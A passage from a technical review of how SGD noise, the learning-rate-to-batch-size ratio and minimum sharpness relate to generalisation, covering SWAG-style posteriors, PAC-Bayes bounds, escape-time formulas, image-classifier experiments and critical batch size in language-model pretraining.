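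The choice between methods often depends on how much memory and computation they need. According to *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026), an ensemble of three needs about three times the peak memory of one model. The Laplace approximation starts from a single fine-tuned model, but *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) says it needs gradients at prediction time and a factorised Hessian, which still takes a lot of memory. SWAG needs only saved adapters, and researchers still use it. *Bayesian Low-Rank Posteriors for Scalable Membership Inference* (2026) keeps 20 snapshots and lowers the learning rate while collecting them, so they do not come from one stationary distribution. It also sets a variance scale of 2 by hand and reports that tuning this scale can improve calibration further. The user therefore chooses the width of the approximate posterior, and the spread of the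 iterates supplies its rough shape.

### What a single minimum leaves out

The main objection to all these methods is that they explore one region of the loss, while separately trained networks reach different regions and make different errors. *Deep Ensembles* (2019) measured the fraction of test images on which two networks disagree. At similar accuracy, networks trained from different random starting points disagreed more than networks sampled around one solution. The difference was larger for harder tasks and more powerful networks. A more accurate normal distribution around one minimum would not remove this difference.

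One reply is to fit a separate normal distribution around each of several solutions, as in the ensembles of SWAG models above. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) introduced this method as MultiSWAG. On blurred CIFAR-10 images, it beat ordinary ensembles with the same small number of training runs. But averaging the snapshots within each run also beat them, so the gain did not come only from the random draws. MultiSWAG also needs several training runs, while SWAG needs only one.

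Another reply is that a single region may contain enough variety. Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is a Single Basin?*, tested this with five snapshots from one long run at a constant learning rate, using as much computation as five separate runs. On CIFAR-10, averaging the snapshots' predictions gave 94.0% accuracy, close to the 94.4% from averaging separately trained networks. On CIFAR-100 it gave 75.0%, compared with 78.2% for the separate networks and 73.4% for one network alone, so the snapshots provided only about a third of the improvement over a single network. They then trained networks within one region to imitate the members of a real ensemble, which closed much of the gap. Varied solutions therefore exist near a single minimum, but SGD noise does not reliably lead to them without information from other regions.

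## Does a higher ratio of learning rate to batch size improve generalisation?

A network generalises well if its loss and error rate on fresh data are low. Around 2017, several groups proposed that small batches and large learning rates improve generalisation because they raise η/B, which increases the noise in training. In image classifiers trained for many passes over a small dataset, test accuracy rises with η/B over a wide range. There is little sign of this effect in one-pass training. The normal distribution around a minimum does not explain why the effect occurs.

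### The claim and the linear scaling rule

Keskar and colleagues reported that large-batch training tends to end at sharp minima, where the curvature is high, and that the resulting networks do worse on test data. An intuitive explanation is that the test loss resembles a slightly shifted copy of the training loss. A shift of δ in a direction of curvature h raises the loss by about hδ²/2, which is smaller at a flat minimum. Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues then argued in *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* (2017) that the key quantity is η/B and not the batch size alone.

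Engineers already had a related rule for training on many processors at once. The linear scaling rule of Goyal and colleagues (2017) multiplies the learning rate by k when the batch size is multiplied by k. *Study on the Large Batch Size Training of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that this rule, combined with a gradual increase of the learning rate at the start, let them train a classifier on the large image dataset ImageNet in under an hour.

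The rule does not depend on a stationary distribution. Over k updates, SGD subtracts η/B times the sum of kB example gradients from θ. If θ barely moves during those updates, a single update on the same examples with batch size kB and learning rate kη subtracts almost the same amount. η/B is therefore the weight of each example's gradient in the change to θ.

In experiments that train for a fixed number of epochs, the accumulated learning rate is proportional to η/B, because each epoch has n/B updates. Doubling the ratio therefore doubles the noise level and also takes the network twice as far along the path of gradient descent. A correlation between η/B and test accuracy could reflect either change.

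### What the local normal law leaves out

The covariance (η/B)Σ describes motion around a given minimum. The formula takes H and C at that minimum as inputs, so it can't predict which minimum SGD reaches. Within one basin, a higher η/B raises the average training loss, and it also raises the test loss if the test loss curves upwards there. Any benefit must come from reaching a different minimum or a different part of a valley. *Stochastic Gradient and Langevin Processes* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about earlier explanations based on the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process.

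*Width of Minima Reached by Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018), the published version of the work by Jastrzębski and colleagues, gives one such explanation. If C = H and the loss at the minimum is zero, the average loss is (η/4B) tr H, so if two runs have the same average loss, the one with the higher η/B must have the smaller tr H. But the formula doesn't imply that the two losses are equal. The assumptions also conflict, because C is zero where every example has zero loss, while H generally is not.

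Luo and Wang (2020) use the general formula with tr C in *How Many Factors Influence Minima in SGD?* and warn that the version with tr H may fail outside its special case. Without a fixed relation between C and H, the average loss does not determine the curvature.

### A PAC-Bayes bound from the stationary distribution

PAC-Bayes theory bounds the average test loss of random parameters with a distribution Q. He, Liu and Tao (2019), in *Control Batch Size and Learning Rate to Generalize Well*, take Q to be the stationary normal distribution of SGD. For a loss between 0 and 1 and n training examples, their bound is equivalent to

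average test loss ≤ average training loss + √[(KL + log(1/δ) + log n + 2)/(2n − 1)],

which holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set. KL is the divergence of Q from a prior distribution. For a standard normal prior with the same centre as Q,

KL = ½[(η/B) tr Σ − d log(η/B) − log det Σ − d].

Its derivative with respect to η/B is ½[tr Σ − d/(η/B)]. The divergence therefore falls as η/B rises only while

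(η/B) · tr Σ < d.

The left side is the total variance of the iterates, so the condition holds when the average variance per parameter is below 1, the variance of the prior. Network weights normally fluctuate far less than that. He and colleagues justify the condition by pointing to the large number of parameters, and conclude that a higher η/B tightens the bound.

This conclusion leaves out the average training loss, which rises by (η/4B) tr C. Suppose C = H, d is one million, n = 50,000, η = 0.1 and B = 100. The square-root term is then about 5.7, although the loss cannot exceed 1. Doubling η/B lowers this term to 5.4. If tr H = 1,000, doubling η/B also raises the training loss from 0.25 to 0.5 under the quadratic formula, which cancels most of the reduction.

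The bound doesn't clearly favour flat minima either. When C = H, Σ is I/2 and the divergence depends only on d and η/B, so curvature affects the bound only through the training loss. The calculation also centres the prior at the minimum, which SGD finds from the data, whereas a standard PAC-Bayes prior must not depend on the training set. Centring the prior elsewhere would increase the divergence by half the squared distance between that centre and the minimum. This would not change how the divergence varies with η/B around a given minimum, but would make the bound even looser.

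Later bounds depend on batch size in different ways. In *Learning Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds from Optimization* (2022), the bound falls as η/B rises, for learning rates from 0.02 to 0.1 and batches of 64 to 1,024. *On the Generalization of Models Trained with SGD* (2021) splits its bound into a term for the training path and a term for flatness. Changing either η or B moves the two terms in opposite directions, so their sum has no simple relation to η/B.

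*Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) fitted powers of the batch size B to two approximate bounds. At a learning rate of η = 0.01, one bound was proportional to B^(−0.136) and the other to B^0.078. At η = 0.05, the exponents were −0.237 and −0.152. In three of the four fits, the bound falls as batch size increases, contrary to the original claim that a higher ratio of learning rate to batch size improves generalisation. A falling bound is therefore weak evidence about the test error.

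### Escape from sharp basins

If a barrier separates two minima, noise can eventually carry the iterate across it. For independent noise of equal strength in all directions, C = σ²I, a classical formula from physics gives the expected number of updates needed to leave minimum a over the saddle point b:

T ≈ [2π/(η|λ_b|)] · √(|det H_b|/det H_a) · exp(2BΔL/(ησ²)).

Here ΔL is the barrier height and λ_b is the negative curvature at the saddle. Dai and Zhu (2018), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Large Batch Training in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, used this result to explain why large-batch training ends at sharp minima. With ΔL = 0.1, σ = 1 and η/B = 0.01, the exponent is 20. Doubling the batch size raises the exponent to 40, so escape takes almost 500 million times as many updates. A run with a low η/B therefore stays in practically any basin with a barrier of that height.

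Under this kind of noise, the time SGD takes to escape a basin depends much more on the basin's depth than on its sharpness. Quadrupling the curvature at the minimum in one direction just halves the escape time, so SGD can leave a shallow flat basin long before a deep sharp one.

In the long run, the share of time near a minimum with loss L and Hessian H is proportional to

exp(−2BL/(ησ²)) / √(det H).

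In the long run, SGD favours the flatter of two minima with equal loss by a factor that does not depend on η/B. A higher ratio only brings SGD to this long-run distribution sooner. If the losses differ, a higher ratio weakens the preference for the lower loss, so flatness matters more. Dai and Zhu warn that reaching the long-run distribution can take time exponential in the number of parameters. Their later paper, *On Large Batch Training and Sharp Minima* (2021), develops the same approach and extends it to SGD with momentum.

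Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics*, replaced the uniform noise with C = H, which makes sharpness much more important. Their escape time is

T ≈ [2π/(η|λ_b|)] · exp[(2BΔL/η)(s/h_a + (1 − s)/|λ_b|)],

where h_a is the curvature at the minimum along the escape direction and s is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the path. Take 2BΔL/η = 20, |λ_b| = 1 and s = ½. Raising h_a from 1 to 10 lowers the exponent from 20 to 11, so the escape is about 8,000 times faster. With uniform noise, the same change would speed it up only about threefold.

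The derivation assumes normal noise, a quadratic loss near the minimum and the saddle, and a single most likely route between them. It also assumes that the noise is weak and that the iterates are close to equilibrium within the basin before they leave. To obtain the noise covariance at the saddle, Xie and colleagues replace negative curvatures with their absolute values, a step that the likelihood identity behind C = H does not justify. Simulations on a standard test function with several minima followed the predicted dependence on η, B and sharpness, with correlations above 0.99, but this function is far simpler than a network's loss.

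Other assumptions about the noise give a different law. If the noise variance of one example is cL, in proportion to the loss, the one-dimensional calculation gives an escape time that grows like

(L_b/L_a)^(2B/(ηc)).

*Powerlaw escape rate of SGD* (2022) derives a power law of this type. The exponent still contains B/η, but the ratio of the losses replaces their difference. At a minimum with zero loss, the noise vanishes and the predicted escape time is infinite.

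Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues study non-convex losses more generally. They prove matching upper and lower bounds on the time SGD needs to reach a global minimum. This time depends mainly on the set of obstacles between the starting point and the minimum that is hardest to overcome, so the starting point matters as well as the shape of the minimum.

#### Selection by stability

SGD can also avoid sharp minima without crossing a barrier by noise, because it cannot stay where its updates are unstable. In the one-dimensional model with varying curvature, stability requires

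η(h² + ω²/B) < 2h.

For large batches, the stability condition excludes curvatures above 2/η, a limit that does not depend on batch size. The condition depends on the ratio only when variation between examples dominates, where it becomes (η/B)ω² < 2h. Large learning rates can thus have effects that a smaller batch does not reproduce. *Special Properties of Gradient Descent with Large Learning Rates* reports such effects in theory and experiments, including a case where gradient descent escapes a local minimum without mini-batch noise.

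### Drift along connected minima

Where minima form connected valleys, noise can move the iterate slowly along them without crossing a barrier. In a simple model with two weights, a and b, the prediction is ab for every example and the labels are y = 1 + ε, where the noise ε has variance σ². Every point with ab = 1 minimises the expected squared loss ½(ab − y)². The curvature across this valley is a² + b², so the valley is flattest where |a| = |b| = 1.

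Let g be the average of ab − y over a batch. One SGD update subtracts ηgb from a and ηga from b. Substituting these changes shows that the update multiplies a² − b² by exactly

1 − η²g².

Near the valley, g² averages about σ²/B, so each update shrinks the difference between a² and b² by a fraction of about η²σ²/B on average. As the difference shrinks, the weights drift towards the flattest point. Gradient descent on the expected loss stops moving once it reaches the valley, because g is zero there.

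This drift is much slower than relaxation across the valley. With η = 0.01, B = 32 and σ = 1, the drift takes about 320,000 updates, whereas relaxation at a = 2 and b = ½ takes about 24. In one pass over n examples, the total drift is nσ²(η/B)², so doubling η/B quadruples it.

The term ½∇³L[V] in the average gradient, where V is the covariance of the iterates, causes both the drift and the stationary bias. Curvature cancels this term across the valley but not along it. For label noise with C = σ²H, this term equals the gradient of the average excess loss, (ησ²/4B) tr H. The iterates therefore drift toward points where their fluctuations raise the loss least.

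Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Regularization for Deep Neural Networks Driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck Like Process*, analysed this mechanism for networks trained with fresh label noise at every step. Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, extended the analysis to other noise covariances and derived the motion along the valley over a number of updates proportional to 1/η².

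Li, Wang and Arora also proved a benefit for generalisation in one model, a linear regression in which each coefficient is a difference of two squared weights and only κ of the d coefficients are nonzero. SGD with label noise recovers the coefficients from on the order of κ log d examples. Gradient descent needs on the order of d examples if it starts in the regime where the model behaves almost like an ordinary linear one.

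The drift requires noise that persists in the valley, so it stops if a network fits fixed labels perfectly. Noise with a different covariance can push the weights in another direction. A flatter point also does not necessarily generalise better. In the two-weight model, the drift leaves the product ab essentially unchanged, so every prediction stays essentially the same.

### Experiments on image classifiers

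Jastrzębski and colleagues trained small fully connected networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, with η from 0.005 to 0.1 and B from 25 to 1,000. After 200 epochs, most networks classified nearly all training images correctly. As η/B increased, curvature fell and validation accuracy rose from roughly 88.5% to 90%. Runs with the same ratio had similar accuracies.

He et al. ran the largest of these experiments. They trained 1,600 networks of two architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using 20 learning rates from 0.01 to 0.20 and 20 batch sizes from 16 to 320. They kept the learning rate and batch size constant during each run and used no momentum. For each pair of architecture and dataset, the rank correlation between B/η and test accuracy was between −0.94 and −0.98.

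A rank correlation measures how consistent a trend is, but not how large. All networks trained for 200 epochs, so those with a high η/B also had a larger accumulated learning rate. He and colleagues report that training error was almost zero in every network, which makes simple undertraining less likely. However, networks can keep changing after they fit the data. They also used each network's highest test accuracy over all epochs, which is slightly optimistic. In one of the four combinations, accuracy was not significantly related to the learning rate at batch sizes of 32 and 48, so the trend may level off or reverse at high ratios.

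Dai and Zhu's MNIST experiments gave a less favourable result. Over 180 epochs, networks with a higher η/B reached flatter regions sooner and had lower training loss, but after about 100 epochs the networks with a lower ratio had lower test loss.

#### Changing the noise alone

Cheng and colleagues separated the effect of the noise from that of the learning rate. They first trained a simple convolutional network and a VGG19 network on CIFAR-10 for 2,000 epochs, with learning rates η from 0.001 to 0.128 and batch sizes B from 32 to 512. Test accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of η/B. At a given ratio, neither η nor B made a significant further difference.

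They then added a multiple of the difference between two extra mini-batch gradients to each update in runs with a low ratio. This difference is zero on average, so it adds noise without changing the average step. In one set of runs, the extra noise raised the noise covariance to eight times its original level. In another, it raised the covariance for batches of 256 or 512 to the level for batches of 128. Test accuracy improved in both cases and was close to the earlier trend line.

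This is the best evidence that noise itself can improve generalisation, because η and the number of updates stayed the same. It also suggests that the covariance of the noise matters more than its exact distribution. But both networks lacked batch normalisation and dropout, which are common regularisers. The experiments also do not show whether the noise worked through escape, drift or something else.

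Li, Malladi and Arora (2021) made a similar comparison on CIFAR-10 in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)*. SGD with batches of 125 reached a test accuracy of 89.4%. Full-gradient descent reached 89.3% with added normal noise of the same covariance, and 75.5% without it. All three used an initial learning rate of 0.8. The gap of 14 points probably overstates the benefit of noise, because an interaction between normalisation and weight decay caused a sudden drop in the accuracy of noiseless gradient descent.

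### When the scaling rule fails

If only η/B mattered, multiplying η and B by the same factor would never change the result. Jastrzębski and colleagues tested this by starting from η = 0.1 and B = 50 and raising both together. The table gives the best validation accuracy in each run, averaged over five runs.

| Factor applied to η and B | 12,000 training examples | 45,000 training examples |
|---|---|---|
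| 1 | 83.0% | 90.4% |
| 5 | 82.5% | 90.3% |
| 9 | 81.4% | 90.0% |
| 11 | 81.0% | 89.7% |
| 13 | 69.3% | 89.1% |
| 15 | 77.5% | 88.6% |

At a factor of 15, at least one run diverged in each column. The rule works well for moderate factors but fails at a smaller factor on the smaller dataset.

Li, Malladi and Arora derived a test that uses one run to predict when the continuous-time approximation of SGD fails. It applies to networks whose output stays the same when all their weights are scaled up by the same factor. Normalisation layers can give a network this property. Every gradient is then perpendicular to the weight vector, so each update adds η²(G + N) to the vector's squared length, where G = |∇L|² and N = tr C/B, while weight decay reduces it. The continuous-time approximation includes only N, so it fails when G is no longer small compared with N.

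They count the scaling as successful if G, the suitably rescaled N and the squared weight length all stay within a factor of √2 of their original values. Multiplying η and B by k must then fail once

k > 2(1 + N/G).

When N is much larger than G, the largest workable batch is about 2 tr C/|∇L|². The factor √2 worked well in experiments but does not follow from the theory. For one residual network on CIFAR-10, the test predicted failure at a batch size of 1,024.

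To check this, Li, Malladi and Arora simulated the continuous-time equation by taking smaller steps with amplified noise. At the batch size of 1,024, the simulation followed a different path from SGD, as predicted. In ordinary settings, the simulation reached about the same test accuracy as SGD, so neither the finite step size nor the non-normal shape of the noise was essential for good generalisation there.

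### Is noise necessary?

Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the full gradient at every step. Without further changes, full-gradient training did much worse than SGD. With longer training, gradient clipping and an explicit penalty on the size of mini-batch gradients, the network reached over 95% test accuracy, about the same as their SGD baseline.

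The average squared length of a mini-batch gradient is |∇L|² + tr C/B. The penalty therefore steers training away from regions with strong gradient noise, as the drift can. The experiment shows that randomness isn't necessary for good generalisation, but it is compatible with the idea that SGD noise acts as a regulariser. If so, the best η/B should depend on how much other regularisation the user applies. A large study by Shallue and colleagues (2019), cited by Li, Malladi and Arora, found that the relation between batch size and test error depends on many other training settings.

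The link from flatness to generalisation is also uncertain. *Recent advances in deep learning theory* (2020) cites Dinh and colleagues' objection that most measures of flatness are ill-defined. In the two-weight model, a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 give identical predictions, but the curvatures are 2 and about 100. Rescaling a ReLU unit can also change the curvature without changing the predictions. High curvature therefore can't cause poor predictions by itself. Curvature may still correlate with test error among the networks SGD finds, because SGD does not choose the scale of the weights arbitrarily.

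### Language models trained in about one pass

Most of this evidence comes from networks trained on the same images dozens or hundreds of times. Language-model pretraining often uses most of its data only once, so the training loss directly estimates the loss on new text from the same source. Gradient noise then has little overfitting to prevent, but the fluctuations it causes still add to the loss until the learning rate falls.

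In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) tested this on image and language data. In one-pass training, small batches did not improve the final solution. When they reduced the noise partway through a run, the loss dropped to the curve of a run with low noise throughout. This suggests that the noisy run had been fluctuating around nearly the same path.

The remaining question is how to use computation efficiently. To second order, one SGD step changes the expected loss by

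−η|∇L|² + (η²/2)[∇LᵀH∇L + tr(HC)/B].

At the best learning rate, the expected reduction in loss from one step is proportional to 1/(1 + B_noise/B), where B is the batch size, B_noise = tr(HC)/(∇LᵀH∇L), H is the Hessian and C is the covariance of the per-example gradients. Doubling the batch nearly doubles the progress per step when B is well below B_noise, but adds little when B is well above it. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues, 2018) introduced this analysis and the simpler estimate tr C/|∇L|², which also limits the linear scaling rule.

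Recent studies of language models mostly concern this critical batch size, beyond which larger batches save few steps. In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) found that it grows mainly with the amount of training data and much less with model size. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) found that it starts near zero, rises quickly and then levels off as training proceeds. By increasing the batch size during training, they reached a slightly lower loss with a one-billion-parameter model in 43% fewer steps.

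In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) trained stably with batches as small as one sequence, and their results matched or beat those from larger batches for the same computation. They adjusted β₂ so that Adam's average of squared gradients covered the same number of tokens at every batch size. Poor Adam settings may explain some earlier failures of small batches. Smaller batches also allow more updates on the same data, so the gain does not require flatter minima.

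Given these results, a higher η/B is unlikely to improve generalisation much in one-pass pretraining. With Adam, the variance near a minimum can scale as η/√B, so η/B is not the right measure of the noise. The older findings may still apply when training makes many passes over a limited dataset, as in some fine-tuning. In that case, a difference in test error between batch sizes can be attributed to noise only if the learning rate, weight decay and training length were tuned separately for each batch size.
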